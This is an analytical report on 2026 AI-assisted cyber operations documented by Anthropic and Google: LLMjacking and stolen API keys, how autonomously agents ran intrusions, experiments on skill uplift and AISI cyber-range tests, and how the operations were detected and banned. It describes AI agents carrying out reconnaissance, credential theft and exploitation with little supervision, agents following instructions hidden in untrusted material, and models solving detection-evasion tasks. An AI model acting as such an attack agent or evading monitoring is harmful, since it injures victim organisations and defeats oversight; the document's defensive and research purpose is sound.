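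Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations' total losses reached $1 million before they cut off the attacker. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. The Google passages quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* don't support the article's claim that costs can reach six digits in six minutes.

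*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. It also describes a reseller who could offer unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month only because the usage was billed to someone else. One victim was left with almost $1 million in costs, equal to more than 16,000 of those monthly payments.

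In several of the incidents, the victim hadn't been using AI services. The attackers got into its cloud account and turned them on, so even a company with no AI keys to steal can be billed for AI use.

These are probably among the worst cases, since a company that loses a few hundred dollars is unlikely to call Mandiant. The figures are also weak evidence about attackers like GTG-50029, who used stolen keys to hide and had reason to keep the bills low.

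Google, like Anthropic, describes a trade in which some groups specialise in break-ins and others in resale. Google calls the resellers' systems "LLM Mixers". According to TechRadar, these systems pool stolen credentials, measure each customer's use and hide where the requests come from.

#### Who buys the access?

Some buyers want stolen access for attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the security company Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. One seller offered a tool that uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a list of targets. Buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and set a spending limit. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this. The study shows that criminals are marketing products around stolen keys, but it doesn't show how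 many they sell.

Other buyers want AI models that they cannot afford or that are not available where they live. Anthropic reports that Chinese AI companies usually reach Claude through proxy services called "transfer stations", which get around its regional restrictions with fake identities and stolen payment cards and API keys. Some of these services also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data, so buyers can lose confidential information even if they never install anything.

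Cheap access can also come from sources other than stolen keys. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that let other programs use the free access AI companies offer in their own apps. Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. Nearly all the AI services whose terms the researchers could check forbid at least one of the practices involved, but using free accounts this way is different from stealing a paying customer's key. Pogorelec mentions a reseller that charged about a twentieth of the official price for GLM, a Chinese model. Anyone can download and run GLM, so the low price doesn't prove theft.

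Attackers also look for AI systems that companies have left open to the internet. Researchers at Pillar Security set up decoy systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day (Techzine). They linked the attacks to an operation that found open systems, checked that they worked and sold the access. One automated scanner can produce many sessions, so the total is a poor measure of how many criminals are involved.

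### How can customers protect their access?

Anthropic advises companies to treat AI keys and agent integrations as seriously as the passwords and keys to their live systems, and to buy AI access only through authorised channels. Google recommends more specific measures, each of which helps against only some of these thefts.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
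| Search public code, apps and containers for exposed keys | Scanners like GTG-50029's | Theft from inside a company or its vendors |
| Limit each key to certain models and amounts, and cap spending | Huge bills | An attacker who stays under the limit and wants cover |
| Use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing | Theft of passwords | Use of a stolen API key, which needs no sign-in |
| Raise an alarm when someone switches on a new AI service | Attackers who activate AI in a hacked cloud account | Misuse of a service the company already uses |
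| Buy only from authorised sellers | Fake resellers such as GTG-50021 | Accidental exposure of keys |

Spending caps are probably the easiest of these measures to set up, and they would have prevented most of the damage in Google's most expensive cases. They would have done much less against GTG-50029, who spread the work over many keys. To catch that kind of misuse, a company has to monitor what its keys are used for as well as what they cost. For example, it could look for nighttime requests to write exploits from a key normally used to answer customers' questions about deliveries.

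The GTG-50020 case also suggests that companies building AI products shouldn't give an AI system that reads material from strangers access to any key whose theft would seriously harm the company, because the system may follow instructions hidden in that material. A test sandbox can use a separate key with a small budget, which the company can cancel without interrupting its customers' service.

Companies that discover a key has been stolen should cancel it immediately, but they also need to find out how the attacker got it. If a credential stealer is still running on an employee's laptop, the company should create the new key on a different device and clean the laptop before anyone signs in on it again.

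## How much of the attacks did AI carry out by itself?

AI agents did much of the reconnaissance, the work inside victims' networks and the copying of data, while people mostly chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic doesn't estimate the split for any of the six groups, although it estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign it reported in November 2025. Readers have to judge the split from the case studies, which cover some stages of the attacks in detail and leave out others.

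### Levels of autonomy

Anthropic describes roughly three levels of autonomy, and the freight company's attacker could have worked at any of them. At the lowest level, the attacker asks Claude for help with a phishing page or a piece of malware, then uses it without Claude. At the middle level, the attacker picks the freight company and has Claude run commands in its network, collect passwords and copy the data. At the highest level, the attacker has a team of agents look for weaknesses at several companies, break in and steal data for hours or days with little supervision.

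Anthropic places GTG-20006, the Russian-linked spies, at the middle level. It places the ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014), the criminals who attacked AI companies (GTG-50020) and the French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) at the highest. It also gives two examples of work that ran without human involvement. Agents collected public documents for the Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, and scheduled jobs renewed tokens GTG-20006 had stolen and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The fake reseller GTG-50021 doesn't belong on the range because Anthropic doesn't describe it using Claude in its attacks.

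Most groups worked in several ways, so a group's place on this range is only a rough guide. Anthropic calls one of GTG-50020's workflows human-directed. The operator kept a file for each target that defined what to attack, and agents searched for weaknesses and retested anything that seemed to give access. In a second workflow, agents worked unsupervised, testing websites for common flaws and exploiting those they found. The hacktivist also used Claude at more than one level, developing the WordPress exploit with it in a single session.

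"No human involvement" can also describe very simple software, such as a scheduled job that renews a token the same way every time. Programmers had such jobs long before language models. The theft of a software provider's data, on which agents spent about 34 hours, is better evidence of autonomy because the agents did nearly all the work in an unfamiliar system. But even in that case, Anthropic doesn't report how often the operator checked on the agents or corrected them.

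### Who did what at each stage?

The table covers the five groups that used Claude in attacks. "Both" means AI did part of the work and people did or directed the rest. "Unclear" means Anthropic doesn't specify AI's part or doesn't describe that stage.

| Stage | GTG-20006 | GTG-50014 | GTG-10007 | GTG-50020 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Both: people decided, AI built phishing lists | People | Both: scans added new targets | People | One person |
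| Reconnaissance | AI | AI in one theft, otherwise unclear | AI | AI | AI |
| Making tools | Both: AI built and repaired them, people revised skills | Both: AI helped build export tools | Both: people set up the workflows, AI wrote exploits | Unclear; used a public framework | Both: exploit and doxxing site |
| Break-in | Both: AI ran the phishing | Unclear in most cases | Both | AI in one workflow, both in the other | Unclear who ran the exploit |
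| Spreading inside | AI, under direction | AI, often with only a general goal | AI, with an operator involved | Unclear | AI explored; the rest is unclear |
| Taking data | AI | AI did nearly all the work in one theft | AI | AI collected credentials; the rest is unclear | AI in one theft, otherwise unclear |
| Keeping access | AI | AI helped create tokens; the rest is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
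| Using the results | Unclear | People extorted and sold; AI helped build a card shop | AI summarised, people read | People sought payment | One person published |

GTG-20006 has the most complete record, and Anthropic uses it as its example of AI use across the whole kill chain. The records for the other groups have gaps, especially in how they broke in and kept their access. AI may well have helped with those steps too, but the case studies don't establish that it did.

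Anthropic cautions that people kept "the decisions that matter most to them", meaning they were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. The first-row entries for GTG-50014 and GTG-50029 are based largely on this general statement.

GTG-10007 is a partial exception, because people set the direction but the software then found further organisations to scan. The group's reconnaissance workflow started from selected industries, searched for exposed systems, and used the findings from each round to add targets for the next. The group used this workflow on foreign government and diplomatic agencies and on more than a dozen Chinese companies.

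The same case shows that a person may do little in an intrusion Anthropic calls "hands-on". Once the group had access to an internal network, the AI assistant listed the machines, collected credentials, copied data out and moved on to the next machine. The operator apparently acted more as a supervisor than as the person typing the commands.

AI also influenced the reviewing that people kept for themselves. GTG-20006 had AI organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, far more than a few people could read. If the operators looked only at what the AI showed them, the AI had made many of the decisions about what was worth reading.

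### Did a person really make every targeting decision?

Anthropic's two descriptions of the human's role in GTG-20006 seem hard to reconcile. In its overview of autonomy, Anthropic says that a human made "each individual targeting decision". In its case study, it says that the human engaged "primarily" to modify the Claude Code skills behind the workflows. Deciding on every target would seem to require substantial involvement beyond modifying skills.

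The two statements conflict less in context. The second comes at the end of a paragraph on the group's phishing workflows, and if it applies only to those workflows, the operators could still have directed the break-ins closely. Anthropic also writes that AI ran commands and moved through networks "under the actor's direction".

The phishing is harder to explain, because the group had AI build its lists of people to phish. If every recipient counts as a target, a person would have had to approve each name, and the case study doesn't mention anyone doing so. The statements are more consistent if a "targeting decision" means choosing an organisation. An operator could choose a ministry in a minute, leave the AI to find its staff and send the emails, and then spend an afternoon improving a skill.

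That reading is probably right, but it gives humans a smaller role than "each individual targeting decision" suggests. It also can't apply to everything the group did. In the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, for example, the group collected guests' data before picking its targets.

### Did AI run a majority of the operations?

Anthropic claims that AI "enabled" a majority of the operations "via direct execution or orchestration". Whether the case studies support this depends on what counts as an operation. If each group counts as one operation, the claim holds, since five of the six groups had AI carry out at least some steps.

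The share of individual break-ins that AI carried out is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't give enough detail for readers to count them. It mentions about ten victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates, some of which may be the same company, and it credits agents with nearly all the work in only one theft. In the theft that affected thousands of a software vendor's customers, it describes Claude more as an assistant that explained interfaces and helped build tools. It doesn't specify AI's part in the break-ins at the technology provider or the airline. But it writes that the affiliates' intrusions often resembled vibe hacking, in which the AI runs the scripts, so it's also plausible that AI carried out most of the break-ins.

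AI can also enable an operation by executing one essential step while people do everything else, so the claim doesn't mean that AI did most of the work in most operations. The published details give good support for the claim that AI executed essential steps, but only some of them support the stronger claim that it did most of the work.

### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

Some groups didn't have to design their own teams of agents. Companies pay *penetration testers* to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and programmers have published software frameworks, such as *PentAGI*, that let AI agents do much of this work. According to Anthropic, these frameworks give anyone who downloads them much of the scaffolding that the attackers in the November 2025 case used.

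This kind of framework divides a test among several agents and gives them tools. It still needs an AI model, which is one reason stolen API keys are useful to attackers. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used public frameworks, and Anthropic says several operations ran on such frameworks or modified versions of them. GTG-50020's unsupervised workflow used an open-source testing platform connected to a gateway that passed its requests to AI models. Its agents found and exploited flaws in live systems in the same run, whereas a legitimate tester might ask the client before exploiting a flaw.

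Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google also saw attackers use PentAGI and another open-source framework, CAIRN, to target a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on dealing with intrusions that use the ARTEX framework and similar tools.

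The frameworks therefore let attackers run highly autonomous attacks even if they couldn't have built the tools themselves, but neither company reports how often such attacks succeed. Otto writes that the automated tools Google studied sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, which should help defenders who are watching for them.

### Google's six-hour case

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, Google described a comparable attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google's Mandiant investigators traced it to someone who was probably after money. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for collecting other organisations' credentials.

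The attacker used a simple setup that combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions for agents, with text files serving as playbooks for the scanning and the theft. According to the news site CyberInsider, the agents managed the scans, fixed errors as they occurred and switched between internet addresses without continuous human input. Because the traffic came from the victim's own cloud, it looked legitimate to outsiders.

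The attack yielded thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to ITPro, a technology news site, that includes the time spent planning and building the system. The total doesn't show how many of the credentials worked or gave access to anything valuable.

The case resembles those in Anthropic's report. The attacker stole credentials in bulk, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, and used a victim's resources to run the attack, as GTG-50020 did with stolen keys. Google, like Anthropic, found that the techniques weren't new. People also played a similar role, since the attacker had access to the cloud infrastructure before setting up the agents and gave them their playbooks.

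The case is good evidence that small teams of agents can do this kind of work, because it comes from Mandiant's work for victims rather than from Anthropic. Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider names the chatbot, so it could have been Claude, and Anthropic may also have tracked the same attacker.

SiliconANGLE reports that Google hadn't seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google hadn't seen attackers automate the whole process from discovering a zero-day to exploiting it. The narrower claim is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which GTG-50020's agents looked for common website flaws and exploited them without supervision.

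#### Google's November finding

Google went further on 16 November, reporting what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto). The system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", compares widely used software before and after a security update to infer which flaw the update fixed. It then writes an exploit and automatically uses it on systems that may not have the update yet. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

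Whether this was the first depends on the definition, because GTG-50020's unsupervised workflow also found and exploited flaws in one run. But GTG-50020 aimed its agents at particular websites, while exploit_agent starts from a new flaw. People still had to build exploit_agent and supply its API keys. Anthropic's caveat about human decisions covers cases up to August 2026, though, and attackers may already be leaving some of those decisions to AI.

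### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

Anthropic's other caveat is that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but how bad a breach is depends on other things, such as what data the victim held. In several of the most serious compromises in the report, a person directed every step. Anthropic doesn't say which ones, even though they are its strongest evidence that autonomy and harm are separate.

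The case studies also suggest that the more autonomous operations were not necessarily the more harmful ones. GTG-10007's collection fleet ran unattended but gathered only public documents. Claude worked mainly as a programmer on the hacktivist's doxxing site, which exposed personal data from tens of millions of records. Agents carried out almost all of one ShinyHunters theft, which affected roughly 200 customer organisations. Claude reportedly played a supporting role in another, which affected thousands.

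Anthropic's earlier study of 832 banned accounts concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones. This is not necessarily evidence to the contrary, because the study's risk score took into account how much the model contributed to the harm. Attackers who handed more of the work to AI would therefore tend to score higher even if their victims lost no more than other attackers' victims.

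Autonomy can still increase total harm by making more attacks worthwhile. Suppose an attack on a small company takes $500 of someone's time, and one attempt in 20 succeeds and brings in $5,000. The average return is $250, so the attacker loses money. If agents reduce the cost to $50, the same attack makes an average profit of $200, and the attacker has a reason to try it on thousands of small companies. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic similarly argues that autonomy lowers attackers' costs, leaves the payoffs largely unchanged and makes "previously marginal targets viable".

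The argument assumes that agents succeed about as often as people do, and sometimes they may not. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them (Otto). But an attacker can tolerate many failures when each attempt is cheap. In the invented example, agents would still break even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded.

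## Did AI reduce the skill and resources that attackers need?

AI probably helped skilled attackers do more and let small groups do work that used to take a larger team. It's less clear whether AI lets beginners do an expert's work. None of the attackers in Anthropic's cases was clearly a beginner, but in tests from 2026, AI agents broke into undefended systems with almost no expert help.

The claim comes from a heading in the report, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It can mean at least three things, which the freight company from the invented attack can illustrate:

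- **Novices can do expert work.** A former driver with a grudge and no technical training could steal the customer records.
- **Skilled people can do more.** A criminal who already knew how to steal the records could rob ten freight companies in the time that one used to take.
- **Attacks need fewer people.** The criminal could manage without the programmer they used to pay.

If AI lets novices do expert work, far more people could carry out attacks. If it mainly helps skilled people, the attackers are largely the same as before, and arresting a few of them could still prevent many attacks.

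Anthropic writes that, a year earlier, campaigns like those it describes would have required "many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". It also argues that criminals and state services now have access to the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in what they want. CyberScoop reported this as AI removing the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. But state services still have advantages that AI doesn't provide, such as protection from arrest at home.

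### Who were the attackers?

People with training or experience ran most of the operations.

| Group | What Anthropic or others report about the operators | What the case best supports |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Probably part of a state intelligence service, with its own malware | Skilled people can do more |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of a criminal collective active since at least 2019 | Skilled people can do more |
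| GTG-10007 | Several operators, including two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company | Skilled people can do more, and perhaps trainees can do expert work |
| GTG-50020 | Criminals who had already broken into booking and financial platforms | Skilled people can do more |
| GTG-50029 | One hacktivist of unknown skill | Attacks need fewer people |

The table leaves out the fake reseller, GTG-50021.

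Anthropic lists a state espionage group among its examples of attackers who no longer need many skilled people. This is an odd example, because state services already had skilled people. The group may have needed fewer of them, but Anthropic doesn't report how many people the group had or how many a similar campaign used to involve.

The hacktivist is a better example. Anthropic writes that AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, a term security specialists mostly use for state hacking groups. One person broke into at least 14 organisations and built the doxxing site, which is good evidence that an attack like this doesn't need a team. However, lone hackers broke into large organisations long before language models existed.

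The hacktivist's case is much weaker evidence about skill, because Anthropic doesn't report what the hacktivist could do before using Claude. The hacktivist wrote a key scanner in Rust, a programming language that beginners often find difficult, and thought to infect a victim's backups. Claude may have supplied the knowledge for both, or the hacktivist may have been an experienced programmer who used it to save time. Anthropic could see the conversations, so it may know whether this person asked beginner's questions, but it doesn't say.

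The ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered, and Claude made up for that. This doesn't show that they lacked hacking skill, because even experienced hackers don't know every company's databases.

GTG-10007's search for zero-days may be the closest case to novices doing expert work. Reading a product's machine code to find unknown flaws is specialist work, and two of the operators were still students. However, both had relevant training, and Anthropic doesn't say which members of the team ran the research.

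Anthropic also concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. It still relied partly on GTG-20006's "tradecraft", or characteristic way of working, to connect the group to Russian espionage. This is consistent, because investigators can recognise a group by its habits and choice of victims even if the quality of its tools is no longer much help.

### Were the attacks sophisticated?

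Anthropic also writes that none of the operations "depended on some entirely novel technique". The attackers used stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and devices with known flaws. Low-skilled criminals used stolen passwords and phishing long before AI, so it isn't surprising that unsophisticated attackers can use them now. The attacks were unusual mostly for their scale and coordination, and Anthropic argues that AI has changed how much labour such attacks require.

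The statement about novel techniques seems to contradict other parts of the report. GTG-10007 confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its lab, and the hacktivist exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw. Anthropic describes that exploit under a heading that begins "Novel exploitation" and calls it the campaign's "signature technique" for getting in.

The contradiction mostly disappears if a technique means a general method of attack. The WordPress flaw was new, but it was a race condition, a kind of flaw programmers have known about for decades, so exploiting it wasn't a new technique. The word "depended" also weakens the contradiction, because the hacktivist got into some targets through the victims' mistakes, without the WordPress exploit, and Anthropic doesn't report that GTG-10007's new exploits ever worked on a real target.

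Still, the statement doesn't mean that the attacks were easy. Finding an unknown flaw, even one of a familiar kind, has usually taken expertise, and defenders can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet. The two cases with new flaws may therefore be better evidence that AI replaces skill than the much larger thefts with stolen credentials, but that depends on how much the AI contributed. In the WordPress case, Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist discovered the flaw.

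### Why speed isn't the same as uplift

Measuring how much AI helped attackers requires comparing their results with and without it, but Anthropic gives figures only for attacks that used AI. It cites breaches completed in two to three hours and individuals who handled dozens of victims at once. These figures describe how much work an attacker gets done in a given time.

The 34-hour theft of tokens, for example, averaged about 62 sets an hour. How much AI contributed to that rate depends entirely on what the same attacker could have done without it. The figures in the first column below are invented.

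| Time the same attacker would need without AI | Throughput with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 340 hours | 62 sets an hour | The attacker works ten times as fast |
| 40 hours | 62 sets an hour | The attacker saves 15% of the time |
| The attacker couldn't do it | 62 sets an hour | The whole theft |

The last case is the only one in which AI replaced a missing skill.

GTG-50020 had a history of break-ins, so investigators could compare its earlier operations with its later ones. The comparison would only be approximate because attackers also gain experience and pick different victims. Anthropic doesn't publish such a comparison for any of the groups, so its statements about what would have been impossible a year earlier are expert judgements.

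### What the 832 banned accounts add

Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study of banned accounts covers many more attackers than the September cases and includes 13,873 observations of attack techniques.

About 69% of the accounts developed capabilities such as malware, and 84.4% used techniques for evading defences. The figure for moving through a victim's network was 6.5%, which may understate how many attackers wanted to do this. Anthropic bans accounts when it catches them, so it may have stopped some attackers before they got that far.

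#### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues added points for threat profile, model contribution and impact to get a score from 0 to 100. Security specialists traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total risk zero. Someone who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim could score zero if the factors were multiplied, but is still flagged as worth watching when they are added.

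That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. But it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as the researchers acknowledge. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, so the accounts became more worrying by Anthropic's measure, but this doesn't show that more of the attacks worked.

Better detection may explain part of the rise, and so may the way accounts were selected. Each account needed enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques, which may favour attackers who did a lot with Claude. The strength of this bias could have changed during the year.

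Anthropic also chose the accounts, designed the score and applied it, partly with its own classifiers, so outsiders can't check how it scored borderline cases.

The counts of techniques are somewhat better evidence of a real change because they don't depend on the score. From the first half of the year to the second, looking up accounts inside a system became 8.9% more common and automated copying of data 6.2% more common, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are consistent with attackers doing more after breaking in, but they are modest, and better detection could have affected them too.

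#### Does skill still matter?

Guru and colleagues also tested whether technically skilled attackers had higher risk scores. Skill was part of the score, so they removed it before comparing the two. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was r = 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

The researchers conclude that the attackers who get the most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. This fits the idea that AI makes up for missing skill, but the weak correlation between skill and benefit from AI could have other causes. Skilled attackers may cause more harm, and unskilled ones may need more help from the model. Both would raise an attacker's score, so the two effects would partly cancel out. Errors in judging attackers' skill from their conversations would weaken the correlation further.

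There is also no figure from before AI for comparison. If skill was just as weakly related to risk in 2020, the result doesn't show that AI changed anything. The correlation is also positive, so more skilled attackers tended to score somewhat higher on risk.

The median account used AI for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues similarly argue that such a range might have suggested a well-resourced group five years ago. But asking a model for help with 16 techniques is much easier than using them successfully.

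### Experiments with and without AI

Experiments can provide the comparison that the case studies lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. They randomly gave half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

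AI made little clear difference to whether people could complete an attack. On the easiest of three complete attacks, it raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the results were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may have helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack. Safeguards also slowed people down, with models refusing at least one request from half of those who had AI.

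These participants used 2025 models as chatbots, whereas most of the attackers in Anthropic's report used agents. RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the newer models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that needed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

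This is the best evidence that novices can now do work that was recently too hard for them. Humans had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with a chatbot. But the researchers ran the agents themselves, so they didn't test whether novices would choose a suitable target or notice when the agent had gone wrong. They also saw one model save time by using progress another model had already made on a target, so the short times may slightly understate how long the work takes.

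#### Does AI help skilled people more?

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people with penetration-testing experience spent eight hours attacking identical test networks. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also had the same agent attack the network alone.

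| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which strongly supports the claim that AI lets skilled people do more. Skill still mattered, though, since the best participant worked without AI.

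On its own, the agent scored higher than the average person with AI, which suggests that someone with little skill could do quite well just by starting it. But it never got past the outer part of the network, while most people with AI did. Yu and colleagues found that participants intervened 1,131 times, most often to choose the agent's next step. More interventions came after a break-in than at any other stage, so human judgement may have been most useful there. The comparison is based on only one run by the agent alone, and a stronger model might have managed without help.

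The same researchers surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. Of those who used AI for this work, about 87% said it still needed some human intervention.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. According to the organiser, Hack The Box, 73.3% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

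This seems to conflict with RAND's tentative finding that novices gain more. RAND's evidence for that finding isn't statistically reliable, but the contest also has a limitation. It didn't assign AI to teams at random, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. Using an agent well in early 2026 may also have required knowledge that beginners lacked.

### What can AI models do on their own?

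An attacker needs less skill if a model can complete the attack without help. At the start of 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks with many stages, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. AISI's tests have since made that conclusion out of date.

AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, then checks whether a model can do it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would increase almost sixfold in a year. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than the trend predicted.

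AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and a later version did so in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were available early in the period of Anthropic's cases, had not completed it. Attackers using those models on a similar network would probably have needed to supply some skill or better scaffolding.

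Attackers can also get this level of ability from models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges. A long attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Opus model. No AI company monitors how a downloaded model is used, which helps attackers more than the lower price.

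#### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported the strongest results. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

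GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, a setup mistake gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, also reports a large improvement between model generations. In a test of finding zero-days in real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

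In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that recent progress in AI's offensive cyber capability changes the risk to every organisation. The NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

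These results make it more plausible that novices can carry out expert attacks, but they don't measure what a novice can do with the public versions of the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary user can't do. The results also concern OpenAI's models, so they aren't evidence of what the attackers in Anthropic's report achieved with Claude.

The lack of active defenders may matter even more. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people who can detect and counter an attack. An agent can make noisy mistakes without consequences when nobody is watching the network, but when defenders are watching, somebody has to know when to slow down or stop, and a novice may not. Agents might learn to do this too. Irregular's 22 shorter tasks include some on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once.

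## How did Anthropic detect and stop the operations?

Anthropic reports that it disrupted every operation by cutting off the attackers, building new detections and sharing what it learned. It doesn't explain how it first noticed the cyber operations or how quickly it acted, so outsiders can't judge how well its detection worked. All five groups that used Claude in attacks had stolen data or credentials before Anthropic stopped them. Bans are less effective against attackers who use other people's keys or can switch to another model.

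### The layers of defence

The freight company's attacker would first encounter automated filters. These include classifiers as well as *probes*, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse as it works. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic had updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and expanded its probes to cover more of their typical behaviour.

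A single request often isn't enough to tell an attacker from a legitimate user. An agent that lists the machines on the freight company's network could be working for a thief or for the company's IT staff. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk attackers often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. Anthropic was therefore developing ways to recognise patterns over many steps, such as an agent carrying out a long series of actions alone or deciding for itself where in a network to go next.

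Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates suspicious activity and tries to identify who is behind it, which can make a ban more effective. For example, when Anthropic finds networks of fake accounts collecting Claude's answers to train other models, it tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can act against the whole network instead of banning accounts one at a time.

Anthropic reports banning accounts in two of the six cyber cases, the ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) and the Chinese-speaking group (GTG-10007). For the other four, it says only that it disrupted the activity. Where attackers used stolen keys, disruption may have meant disabling the keys.

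Anthropic then builds new detections from each case. It added monitoring to find and ban activity related to GTG-10007, and took measures to catch the ShinyHunters affiliates if they misused Claude again. Such detections can remain useful after a ban, because an attacker who opens a new account may still use the same methods.

Real-time blocking is meant to stop a harmful request before Claude carries it out, whereas investigations and bans usually come after Claude has done some of the work. Guru and colleagues write that by June 2026 Anthropic had introduced this blocking on its "most capable models" for prohibited activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. They don't list the models, so it's unclear whether the ones the attackers used had this protection at the time.

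Some requests are harder to block because defenders make them too. A penetration tester hired by the freight company needs much of the same help as a thief would. Anthropic therefore directs the riskier work of this kind through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets legitimate defenders keep using its models.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country where it isn't offered, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check. Anthropic describes these checks in the report's chapter on distillation and doesn't mention using them against any of the six cyber groups.

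Finally, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and in the ShinyHunters case it also contacted victims. Victims and governments can take steps that Anthropic can't, such as canceling stolen passwords and arresting people. The web version of the report also lists indicators of compromise for every group except GTG-10007.

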